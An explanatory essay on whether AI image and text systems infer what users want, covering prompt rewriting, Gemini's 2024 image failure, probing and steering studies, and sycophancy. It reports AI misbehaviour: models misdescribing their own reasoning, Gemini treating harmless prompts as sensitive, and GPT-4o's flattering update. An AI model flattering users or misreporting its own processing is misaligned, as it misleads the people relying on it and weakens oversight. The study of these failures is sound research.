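According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the image generator tended to produce people who looked white, female and young, and images that reflected a Western point of view. A prompt such as "A portrait of a veterinarian" doesn't specify race, gender, age or culture.

Words about one part of a scene could also affect another part. One test prompt described a woman playing the violin beside a male guitarist. When the prompt called the guitarist Asian, DALL·E 3 tended to make the violinist Asian too, but when it called him African, the violinist did not change in the same way. A system estimating what the user wants would have no obvious reason to treat the two words differently, but learned associations of different strengths would easily explain the difference.

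### Rewriting the prompt

OpenAI put a language model between the user and the generator. As Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, pointed out, people who used DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT did not prompt it directly. The process had four main steps:

1. The user typed a request. Classifiers checked the conversation for forbidden content, and ChatGPT could refuse.
2. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, wrote a new prompt. If the request was vague, it added details. It also applied OpenAI's rules, which included removing the names of public figures, describing branded objects generically, and giving people specific attributes such as ethnicity.
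3. DALL·E 3 drew a picture from the new prompt.
4. More classifiers inspected the picture and could block it.

OpenAI compared several versions of its prompt rewriting by scoring them against what it called "our idealized behavior". A version that passed the prompt through a second language model scored 77.1. After weighing speed, performance and user experience, OpenAI released a simpler version that scored 64.0. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and they measure how well the prompts followed OpenAI's ideal, not whether users got the picture they had in mind.

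Microsoft, which offered DALL·E 3 to its customers until March 2026, published an example of a complete rewriting in *Prompt transformation*. The rewriting expands the six-word request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" to 86 words. The table sorts the additions, though some of the classifications are debatable.

| Addition | Where it probably comes from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High-rise buildings | The user implied it | A city skyline consists mostly of tall buildings |
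| The Space Needle | The user probably implied it | Many people recognise Seattle by this tower |
| Mount Rainier, Puget Sound and green parks | It is typical | Many pictures of Seattle include them, but a skyline doesn't need them |
| A setting sun and "warm hues" | It is typical | The user gave no time of day |
| "Soft and vivid" paint, with light and shadow | It is typical | This would suit almost any attractive watercolour |
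| None | Company policy | The request doesn't name a person or a brand |

As a rough test, a user has implied a detail if someone who didn't want it would have said so. Suppose that 70 per cent of people who type this request want the Space Needle, and none of them mentions it. Of the 30 per cent who don't want it, 80 per cent say so, which leaves 6 per cent of all users who don't want the tower and don't mention it. Among the people who don't mention it, 0.70/(0.70 + 0.06), or 92 per cent, want it.

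Now suppose that 30 per cent want a sunset and half of them ask for one, while only 5 per cent of the others specify a different time of day. Among the people who mention no time, 0.150/(0.150 + 0.665), or 18 per cent, want a sunset. These figures are invented, but they show that a user's silence can be evidence for one addition and against another. The picture needs some kind of light, and people who hadn't thought about it may be delighted with a sunset, but pleasing them isn't the same as working out what they wanted.

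### Rules and habits in the rewriting

OpenAI's system card has clearer examples of changes that come from policy. In one test, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "A professional basketball player as a jockey". In another, Kim Jong-un playing a ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became "A political leader" doing the same. Both original prompts make clear whom they mean, so the rewriting overrode the request rather than interpreting it.

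An image generator can draw a public figure even when a rewritten prompt omits the name, because other words in the prompt are associated with that person. OpenAI's testers found that suggestive keywords could produce a known public figure, and an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew one in response to "a famous pop-star". The prompt "videogame, plumber" produced Mario in the same way.

If a rewriter replaces the Mona Lisa's title with a description, the picture will probably look less like the original, judging by De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic's tests on famous titles. Keeping the title makes a close copy more likely. The same user, wanting the same picture, could get either rewriting.

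OpenAI also showed that its rules for describing people could be applied where they didn't belong. In its example, a rewritten prompt about a kingdom of potatoes included a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles in the crowd of "potato citizens." OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning or fail to suit an individual user.

Rewriters seem to add some of the same words to different requests. *More Sentences, Please*, an online analysis of prompts based on the titles of 17 lesbian films, compares the descriptions that DALL·E and GPT-5 provided alongside their pictures. For *Desert Hearts*, DALL·E's prompt has a sunset "casting warm tones" over the desert, and GPT-5's has "muted pastels and warm tones". "Warm" was one of the most prominent words in GPT-5's descriptions across the whole set. It also appears in the Seattle rewriting ("warm hues")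 and in OpenAI's cat and otter example ("warm, heartwarming style").

A film romance may well call for warm light, but it is unlikely that the people who asked for a city skyline and for a cat with an otter both implied it. A simpler explanation is that the language models tend to describe warm scenes. These are only a handful of examples, and GPT-5's versions are weaker evidence than DALL·E's because the researcher obtained them by asking GPT-5 afterwards how it had adapted the prompt. GPT-5's versions occasionally include "No logos, no identifiable public figures", which looks like company policy but, for the same reason, may not have been in the prompt that produced the picture.

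An online experiment reported by The Decoder suggests that automatically rewriting prompts can make results worse. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 with 1,891 people and found that rewriting reduced DALL·E 3's advantage over its predecessor by nearly 58 per cent. A 10-point lead without rewriting, for example, would shrink to about 4 points. This shows that a more detailed prompt isn't necessarily closer to what the user wants. OpenAI has since replaced both the rewriter and the generator, so the experiment doesn't show that rewriting hurts current services.

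### Gemini's pictures of people

Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. At the start of the month, it added image generation to the Gemini app, using the Imagen 2 generator. Users soon noticed historically inaccurate pictures, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings (Gizmodo, 2024). Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google suspended Gemini's images of people and published an explanation the next day. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said some responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable".

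Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may want to see a range. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious over time and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

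Google's reasoning about the dog walker was sensible. In Rational Speech Acts terms, it was a claim about the prior, which is what users tend to want in general. A request for a Viking or a German soldier of 1943 is strong evidence of what a particular user wants and should outweigh the prior, but Gemini sometimes gave the prior more weight.

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. It may have changed how a language model rewrote prompts, how the generator drew people, or both. OpenAI's potato citizens look like a similar mistake, and the rewritten prompt behind them is public, but this doesn't show that Gemini failed the same way.

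The Gemini case counts against the idea that image services fail mainly because they follow associations too closely. Pictures captioned "Viking" mostly show people who look Scandinavian, so a generator that reproduced that association would probably have come closer to what these users wanted. Google had added its own view of what users want, but it had formed that view about users in general, before anyone typed a request.

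### Planning and searching before drawing

OpenAI's current services still rewrite prompts. The company's developer guide says this improves performance, and nothing in the published example was obviously added for policy reasons. Developers can read the rewritten prompt in the "revised_prompt" field.

OpenAI's image model can choose whether to edit a picture already in the conversation or generate a new one, unless the developer decides. A follow-up such as "just the painting please" could be a request for either. The system must interpret the message to choose, even if it bases that interpretation on what usually follows such messages.

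ChatGPT Images 2.0 took this further in April 2026 with its thinking mode, which OpenAI says can turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". The language model can gather facts and plan the picture before the generator starts, so it may supply details that would be hard to add by simply rewriting the prompt, such as the correct labels for a diagram.

Google's current image models also reason before producing a final picture. According to Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, developers cannot turn this off in the Gemini 3 image models, although Nano Banana 2 does only a minimal amount by default. The models can generate up to two trial images to test composition and logic, and developers can view these along with the written reasoning. If someone asked for a frowning Mona Lisa, the trial images might show whether the model first drew the familiar smile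 and then corrected it.

Developers can also let Nano Banana 2 search for web pages and pictures. When it uses image search, the response includes the search terms and links to the sources. A researcher repeating the Authors Alliance demonstration could leave search off to rule out the possibility that the model had looked up the painting, then turn search on and see what changed.

Searching can show a model what the Mona Lisa looks like, but not whether the user wants the image for a lecture, a joke or a birthday card. Unless the conversation contains that information, the service has to guess or ask.

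### Asking before drawing

Hahn and colleagues at Google DeepMind built prototypes that ask the user about details the request leaves out. A language model first turns the request into a "belief graph", which lists the things that may appear in the picture, their attributes and the relations between them, with a probability for each possibility. For a homemade breakfast on a wooden table, the graph might give a 9 per cent chance that the food is American and a 35 per cent chance that there is a fork. It also scores how important each item is to the picture.

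The simplest prototype, Ag1, uses a formula to choose its question. It multiplies an item's importance by its entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the possible values have probabilities $p_i$, then

$$\text{score} = \text{importance} \times H, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose the cuisine has an importance of 0.9 and there are four equally likely options. Its entropy is 2, so it scores 1.8. The fork, with a probability of 0.35, has an entropy of 0.93. If its importance is 0.3, it scores only 0.28. The system therefore asks about the cuisine and offers likely answers to choose from. (The importance scores and the four equal options are invented.)

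The second prototype, Ag2, has a language model write the question from the belief graph and the conversation so far. Ag3 gives the language model the conversation and some principles, such as avoiding repetition and reducing uncertainty, but doesn't use the graph to choose questions.

Hahn and colleagues tested them on users simulated by another language model. Each simulated user had a target picture and a detailed description of it, but began with a short prompt that mentioned only the main elements. The prototype then asked questions for 15 turns, and Imagen 3 drew a picture from the expanded prompt. For comparison, Imagen 3 also drew one from the short prompt. A language model that can read images scored how well each picture matched the detailed description.

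| Target pictures | No questions | Ag1 | Ag2 | Ag3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, mostly everyday scenes | 0.298 | 0.583 | 0.663 | 0.775 |
| ImageInWords, realistic pictures and cartoons | 0.371 | 0.506 | 0.570 | 0.662 |
| DesignBench, 30 artistic scenes | 0.353 | 0.685 | 0.855 | 0.955 |

Asking questions clearly helped on this measure. Ag3 scored more than twice as high as the version without questions on two of the sets, but only 1.8 times as high on ImageInWords, less than the "at least 2 times" in the paper's abstract. The improvement was smaller when Hahn and colleagues compared the finished pictures directly with the targets. On ImageInWords, the similarity rose from 0.515 to 0.588. Gemini 1.5 models powered the prototypes, wrote many of the descriptions and judged the matches, which may have inflated the results.

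Raters saw four pictures for each target, one from each of three prototypes and one made without questions. Hahn and colleagues report that raters ranked a prototype's picture first in over 80 per cent of cases, but this would have happened 75 per cent of the time by chance.

For accuracy of content, the picture made without questions came first 18 per cent of the time on COCO, 22 per cent on ImageInWords and 13 per cent on DesignBench, against 25 per cent by chance. It did worse for style, at 10, 16 and 3 per cent. The questions seem to have helped more with how a picture looked than with what was in it, which is plausible because the short prompts already named the main objects.

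### The cost of a question

Fifteen questions is a lot for one picture. The text-based scores levelled off or fell after about 10 turns, although similarity to the target picture kept rising. The simulated users also never lost patience and always had a definite picture to describe. Many real users won't know whether they want a detail, such as a fork in a picture of breakfast, until they see the image.

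Ag3's questions gathered the most information but were also harder to answer. A single question might ask whether the cake was on a plate or a stand and what colour and shape the plate or stand was. Ag1's questions were easier but sometimes wasted. It once asked whether there was a cake when the prompt had already mentioned one. Human raters found problems with no more than 14 per cent of any prototype's questions, but over 15 turns, even a rate of 10 per cent would mean one or two bad questions per conversation.

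Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 regular users of image generators. Fifty-five per cent said the number of attempts needed often frustrated them, and 91 per cent thought clarifying questions might help. But that 91 per cent includes 31.5 per cent who chose only "could help", and the survey asked about proposed features rather than extended use of a finished product.

An image service should decide whether to ask the user a question based on how likely it is to get the picture wrong. Suppose answering a question is one-fifth as much trouble for the user as receiving the wrong picture, and the answer always prevents the mistake. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 20 per cent. The service should probably just give the painting to someone who types "the Mona Lisa", but it may do better to ask the child's age if the user wants the picture "for a child".

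### Which part deserves the credit

Ag1 and Ag2 are designed to infer intent, since the belief graph affects what they ask. The user can also edit the graph, and the system changes the prompt to match. But the probabilities come from a language model and may largely reflect what breakfasts usually look like, so the inference can still depend on learned associations.

Ag3 didn't use the graph to choose its questions, yet it did better on most measures. Hahn and colleagues examined Ag2's reasoning and found that it relied too heavily on the importance scores, so its questions were worse when those scores were wrong.

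Every condition used the same Imagen 3 model, with no extra training for the task. Its pictures improved because it received better prompts, which included new information from the simulated users' answers. Imagen 3 drew what the prompts described without finding out for itself what the users wanted.

OpenAI's service similarly lets researchers separate the language model's errors from the image generator's. Suppose someone requests a frowning Mona Lisa 50 times. The language model includes the frown in 45 of its revised prompts, and 20 of those produce a frown. The other five prompts leave it out and produce smiles. The language model therefore lost the instruction five times, and the generator failed to follow it 25 times. Researchers could then use OpenAI's Image API to send the 45 revised prompts straight to the generator and check whether the failures recur without the language model.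 This is harder with Google's models, because the same model reasons about the request and makes the picture.

A service that uses a language model to rewrite prompts can respond to what a user wants even if its image generator only follows associations between words and pictures. If the rewriting is good, the user may not be able to tell this service from one whose generator anticipates what they want. But a good revised prompt doesn't show whether the language model estimated the user's wishes or followed associations of its own.

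## Whether language models represent the person asking

Researchers have to examine a language model's internal activity to find out whether it estimates what a user wants. If it does, they should be able to read information about the user's aims from that activity, and changing the activity without changing the conversation should make the output suit the new aim. The taxi network trained on random walks met both conditions for the taxi's position. The evidence on whether models represent users' wishes is newer and much more limited.

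Asking a chatbot what it thinks the user wants may not reveal how it produced its answer, because models can misdescribe their own processing. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, instead of the method it had used.

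### Probes and steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. Call one of these lists $h$. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read something from $h$. Suppose researchers have many messages from people who want praise and many from people who want criticism. They look for weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

$$p(\text{wants praise} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

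high for the first group and low for the second, then test the probe on new messages.

Steering changes the activity while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a direction, meaning a list of numbers the same length as $h$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. One common choice for $v$ is the model's average activity when the person asking wants praise minus its average activity when the person wants criticism.

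An accurate probe is weak evidence by itself, because the model may not use the information that the probe reads. Suppose $h$ had only two numbers, both high when the user wants praise, and only the second affected the reply. A probe could read the wish perfectly from the first number, but changing that number would not affect the reply. A probe might also detect only a telltale word such as "proud".

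Real models show a milder version of this problem. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept differed from the one that best changed it.

Steering can mislead too, because a large enough change in almost any direction may disturb the output. Researchers therefore compare the effect of their chosen direction with the effects of random directions applied at the same strength.

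### From the user's traits to the user's intent

Early work on user models looked at who the user was. In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot, to read its estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard displayed these estimates and let users change them. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, later reported similar directions in several other open chatbots. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tracked demographic estimates over up to six further rounds of conversation.

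A user's age can affect what they want, as with the four-year-old's colouring page, but two people of the same age and education may want quite different pictures. Many of these studies also gave the model artificial cues about the user. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar messages to Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.43 when the model had to infer the traits from natural conversations.

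In their own method, the researchers first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each conversation, covering 13 attributes, including whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They then compress the model's activity after the conversation into 128 numbers and insert these into a second copy of the model, which is given a question but not the conversation. Training adjusts the compression and the insertion until the second copy gives nearly the same answers as the first.

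In Llama, altering the 128 numbers switched 78 per cent of answers to the value the researchers had chosen, compared with 13 per cent for random changes. The targeted edits also switched 37 per cent of answers about other attributes, so they weren't very precise.

These answers might reflect estimates that the model formed only because somebody asked. An experiment on refusals partly addresses this concern. When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, it refused the same harmful requests less often. Random changes and changes to the estimate of the user's gender had much weaker effects.

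This meets both conditions for one kind of intent. But the intent has only two values, and its direction is almost the same as the directions for a hostile manner, distrust of AI and low tolerance of errors. The model may have represented the user as generally difficult rather than as having a particular aim. Such a representation could affect whether the model answers, but it could not distinguish a request for a faithful Mona Lisa from a request for a parody.

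### Praise or criticism

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studies a more ordinary kind of wish. People who share something they have made sometimes want recognition and sometimes want criticism. Kwon wrote pairs of messages with identical endings, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one version, the sender first says they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece. In the other, they first ask for blunt criticism.

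Each wish had eight phrasings, and Kwon tested the probe on phrasings not used to train it. In Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe identified the wish every time. A classifier that only counted words did no better than chance, so the probe was not relying on particular words.

Kwon also removed the stated preference. Instead, one sender mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother, and another that it was going in a portfolio. The probe still identified what the sender likely wanted 87 to 95 per cent of the time across six models, while counting words achieved 65 per cent.

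The models' replies did not always reflect this information. The table shows how often each model gave no unrequested feedback when replying to a person who wanted recognition, before and after Kwon steered the model towards recognition.

| Model | Normal replies | Steered replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
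| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The effect was clear in the first three models. The others already did well, which left little room for improvement. In two of the first three, Kwon also tried 48 random directions of the same size, and none changed the amount of feedback as much as the chosen direction did.

The results for Qwen2.5-3B also illustrate why a probe isn't enough. At layer 24, the probe was perfect, but steering there left the share of suitable replies at 67 per cent. At layer 28, steering raised it to 100 per cent.

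The steering may have changed the model's estimate of what the sender wanted, or it may only have suppressed feedback. When Kwon applied the same steering to replies to people who had asked for criticism, the share containing feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model and from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, as either explanation would predict.

Kwon favours the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is only modest evidence, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and two very different directions can still have the same effect on a reply.

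A second pair of wishes gave a weaker result. In 71 to 86 per cent of cases, the probe distinguished senders who wanted sympathy for a difficulty from those who wanted a solution, so the models met the first condition. They failed the second because steering changed the replies no more than random pushes did.

Kwon provides good evidence that small open models carry information about some of a user's unstated wishes, and suggestive evidence that altering that information changes the models' replies. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main steering test used only 60 messages per model. It is worth repeating on larger models.

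### The user's identity in current models

Outsiders cannot read or alter the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but they can change the information those models receive about the user. In *user awareness in frontier models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the names, email addresses and professional backgrounds of 280 people, then set it tasks where the user's identity should not matter.

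The user's identity made a difference, though usually a small one. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in an ethical dilemma and then estimated how likely it was to follow through. Its confidence was 5 percentage points lower when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, than with ordinary users. Her name and affiliation also lowered the confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families.

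The models seldom mentioned the user in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 did so less than 2 per cent of the time, even though their answers changed. A model's written reasoning therefore does not reliably show whether it has taken the user into account.

These results show that current models' output depends partly on who is asking, but they do not show that the models estimate what that person wants. Claude was 14 percentage points more likely to show suspicion towards borderline requests when the user was Emily Bender, the linguist who made the octopus argument. Nothing about her suggests that she would misuse the answers. An association between her name and criticism of AI seems a more likely explanation, though Zhong and colleagues did not test it.

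### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic's best-known evidence that a model anticipates something comes from poetry. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line, which the model ended with "rabbit". They found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had guessed that it wrote word by word without much forethought.

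When they then suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending with "habit" instead. They also inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and in 70 per cent of cases the new line ended with the inserted word. The model usually rebuilt the whole line so that the new ending made sense. In one test, they made the change at different tokens, and it worked only at the line break.

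This is very good evidence of planning in some poems, though the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. It also shows that the model uses the planned word, which probes alone cannot show. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity of models in three families, but when they copied activity from one run of a model into another, only Gemma-3-27B turned out to rely on that information.

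*What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering changed planned rhymes in 23 open models. The two results may be compatible. Steering can add a stronger signal than the model normally produces, so it may show what a model can respond to rather than what it ordinarily uses. The same caution applies to Kwon's results.

However, a plan for the next line concerns the model's own text and would work equally well if nobody read the poem. The user asked for a rhyme, and "rabbit" is one possible rhyme. To show that the model anticipated what a reader wanted, researchers would have to vary what the reader wanted. For example, if a user mentioned that her daughter's rabbit had just died, a model that took her feelings into account might choose "habit" instead. Anthropic's experiments did not include this kind of variation.

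### What somebody in a story believes

Psychologists have long tested whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one test, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". A character who has never looked inside reads the label, and the child has to say what the character thinks is in the bag. In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's newer models solved most of the similar stories he gave them.

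Tomer Ullman then made small changes to the stories. In one version, the bag was transparent, so the character could see the popcorn and the label shouldn't have misled her. GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. As with the base-nine sum, this suggests that the model was following the familiar version of the problem.

In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues gave people and models a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, but was worse at recognising when somebody had accidentally said something tactless. Further tests suggested that GPT-4 could infer what the speaker knew but tended not to commit to a conclusion. Kwon later found a similar gap between the information in a model and the reply it gives. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-4 was also inconsistent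 on BigToM, another large set of stories.

Newer models do better on the standard test. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated how likely a character was to look for an object in each of several containers. People who know where the object is tend to let that knowledge influence their answer. GPT-5 did not, and gave a probability of about 100 per cent to the container that matched the character's belief. GPT-4o gave that container 43 per cent in one condition and about 77 per cent in others.

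Models perform less evenly on more demanding tests. *OmniToM* (2026) tests whether models can set out beliefs explicitly. In one comparison, GPT-5 scored from 73 to 91 across seven kinds of task, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B scored from 55 to 75.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan and act to give someone else a particular belief. The published statistics on its false-belief tasks imply that GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 36 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34 per cent. Two older and smaller Claude models almost never succeeded. All of these models now have successors.

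Language models can therefore now follow a simple story about a mistaken belief. But tracking a character's beliefs is different from tracking those of the person typing. The blog post *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) points out that earlier work on how models represent beliefs internally also mostly used third-person stories. These stories state what each character saw, whereas a user who asks for a picture may leave the model to guess almost everything about their purpose.

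### Hints and indirect requests

Tests of implied meaning are closer to what happens in a chat. Someone who types "I don't know how to start this assignment" has made a statement, but probably wants help. *Implicature in Interaction* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) sorted such messages into indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance, and expressions of feeling. Larger models agreed more closely with people on how to classify the messages. When prompts made the implied intent explicit, people rated the models' replies as more relevant and of better quality.

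Other ways of drawing a model's attention to implied meaning also help. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, put a summary of theories such as Grice's in the prompt and raised scores by up to 9.6 per cent. In larger models, just naming the theories raised them by about 1 to 3 per cent. *Understand the Implication* (2025) reports that training on written reasoning about implied meanings helps.

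The gains from prompting suggest that the models could interpret hints to some extent but didn't always do so. But when Kwon gave Qwen2.5-3B a general reminder to consider what the person was looking for, the share of suitable replies to people who wanted recognition fell from 65 to 45 per cent. An explicit instruction about what to do raised it to 93 per cent. Apparently the general reminder led the model to offer more help.

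*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models could discover users' unstated preferences through conversation. They generally could, but their success varied a lot with the task.

All of these are tests of behaviour, so they make intent inference more plausible without ruling out learned association.

### The missing experiment on the Mona Lisa

None of these studies tests the Mona Lisa request. The studies that altered a model's estimate of the user's intent used small open models that replied in text, and the studies of leading models did not examine their internal representations. Holmov and colleagues found that their models' representations of different users were mostly alike, with a default user who was male, European, middle-income and well-intentioned. A plain eight-word request about a painting gives a model very little information about the user, so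 it would probably change that default very little.

A direct test could use an open chat model that writes prompts for an image generator. Researchers would give it pairs of conversations that use nearly the same words but express opposite wishes. For example, one teacher says that her pupils have seen plenty of parodies of the Mona Lisa but never the original, while another says that hers have seen the original plenty of times but never a parody. Each says she wants her pupils to see what they have missed, then types "generate an image of da Vinci's Mona Lisa".

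The researchers would train a probe to distinguish the two wishes in conversations about other paintings, then test it on the Mona Lisa. If the probe failed, they would have no evidence that the model had represented the wish in that form. If it succeeded, they would steer the model from one wish to the other and compare the prompts it wrote for the generator.

Suppose that, in 100 conversations with teachers who want the original, the model requests a faithful copy 95 times. It does so only 30 times after being steered towards a parody, and 93 times after being steered by the same amount in random directions. That would be good evidence that the direction matters, but not if random steering also reduced the number to about 30.

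The direction might still only make the model write the word "parody". To check, the researchers could apply the same push and ask a different question, such as what to write on a card beside the picture. If the push changes the model's estimate of what the teacher wants, it should affect the card as well as the picture. They should also copy the activity from one teacher's conversation into the other's, as Ma and Rui did with rhymes, to test whether the model relies on the signal at its ordinary strength.

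Finally, researchers could apply the push to the plain request with no earlier conversation, so that every word pointed to the familiar painting. If the model still prompted the generator for a parody, and its other answers changed to match, the words alone could not explain the difference.

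## What the distinction means for trusting an output

Few users of chatbots or image services can probe or steer the underlying model, but all of them have to decide whether to rely on its output. The two explanations help them decide because they predict different mistakes. A system that follows learned associations should go wrong on rare or altered requests, while one that infers intent should go wrong when it misjudges the user.

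### The usual answer in place of the right one

*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives two examples of the first kind of mistake. For the prompts "A yawning orange" and "A shrimp made of steel", the pictures still leaned towards an ordinary orange and an ordinary shrimp. *RADIANCE* (2026) calls this "prior dominance". For instance, a dolphin's usual look can suppress the thorns a user asked for, even if the model can draw dolphins and thorns separately. As with the clocks stuck at ten past ten, the user can at least see that the picture is wrong.

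Mistakes in written answers are harder to spot. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that when three popular language models were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, none gave the correct title or year. A made-up title looks much like a real one, so most readers would have to check a library catalogue to notice the error.

Some wrong answers are closely related to the right one. *FactNet* (2026) reports a test of 2,000 facts in which models, including GPT-4o, which is now rather old, could not look anything up. In 34 per cent of the wrong answers, the model had confused related things, such as ones with similar names. In another 28 per cent, it had swapped dates, for example by giving the year someone died as the year they were born. Both mistakes are expected if models reproduce learned associations, since similar names appear in similar sentences and a person's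 birth and death dates usually appear side by side.

Models also make more mistakes about obscure subjects than about well-known ones. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) scored the accuracy of what models wrote about rivers, disasters and cars. GPT-5 did best at every level of popularity. Llama, a smaller open model, fell from 0.39 on well-known rivers to 0.15 on obscure ones, and from 0.48 to 0.18 on disasters, but scored about the same on well-known and obscure cars (0.33 and 0.35). Llama and Qwen, another open model, were more accurate on obscure subjects when given material from Wikipedia. Comparable scores for the newest models don't seem to be public, so the current size of the gap is uncertain.

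Image generators have a similar weakness. *Unify-Agent* (2026) cites three sets of tests that revealed gaps in the generators' factual knowledge and introduces another for rare identities and concepts.

None of these mistakes shows that a model misunderstood the user. The question about the dissertation is clear, but a model can understand it without knowing the title. Someone who asks for a title presumably wants the real one, and would rather be told that the model doesn't have it than be given an invented one. According to *PhantomBench* (2026), recent work links such inventions to training that encourages models to answer even when they are uncertain. A confident invented answer is therefore partly a failure to serve the user, as well as a failure of memory.

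### Guessing the wrong wish, or the pleasing one

Suppose a user asks for the Mona Lisa and mentions that it's for her daughter's birthday party. The system guesses that she wants something funny and adds a party hat, but she is planning a quiz on famous paintings and needs a faithful copy. Another user says how much he admires the Mona Lisa's thick eyebrows. The woman in the painting has no visible eyebrows, but a system that has learned to please people may give her some. (Associations with "party" and "eyebrows" could produce the same two pictures, so one mistake doesn't identify its cause.)

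The second kind of failure is sycophancy, which means praising, agreeing with or validating a user too much. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) gives the example of a 15-year-old who asks whether it was wrong to get angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In a second version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night" with her coworkers. Both were told that they were not at fault.

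The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that OpenAI soon described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began a full withdrawal on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

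OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together caused the problem. One was a new reward signal in post-training based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, even if the answer wasn't good for them. The ratings also came from many people, so training on them could have taught the model to agree with users in general rather than to better estimate which users want agreement. The episode is very good evidence that training on approval can make a model less trustworthy, but much weaker evidence that the model was inferring what each user wanted.

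Later measurements show that the problem persists. Klem and Peters used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They gave four models 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. GPT-4o then checked whether each reply validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's account. For another 1,000 conflicts, they gave the models each side's version separately and counted how often a model cleared both sides. The table combines all four measures and compares the consumer apps with the developer interface, which most researchers test.

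| Model | Sycophantic in the app | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the developer interface. Klem and Peters suspect that the apps' extra instructions to be warm and supportive contribute to this, but their study design couldn't test it. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in the app, mainly because it cleared both sides in only 43.0 per cent of conflicts there, compared with 82.3 per cent through the developer interface.

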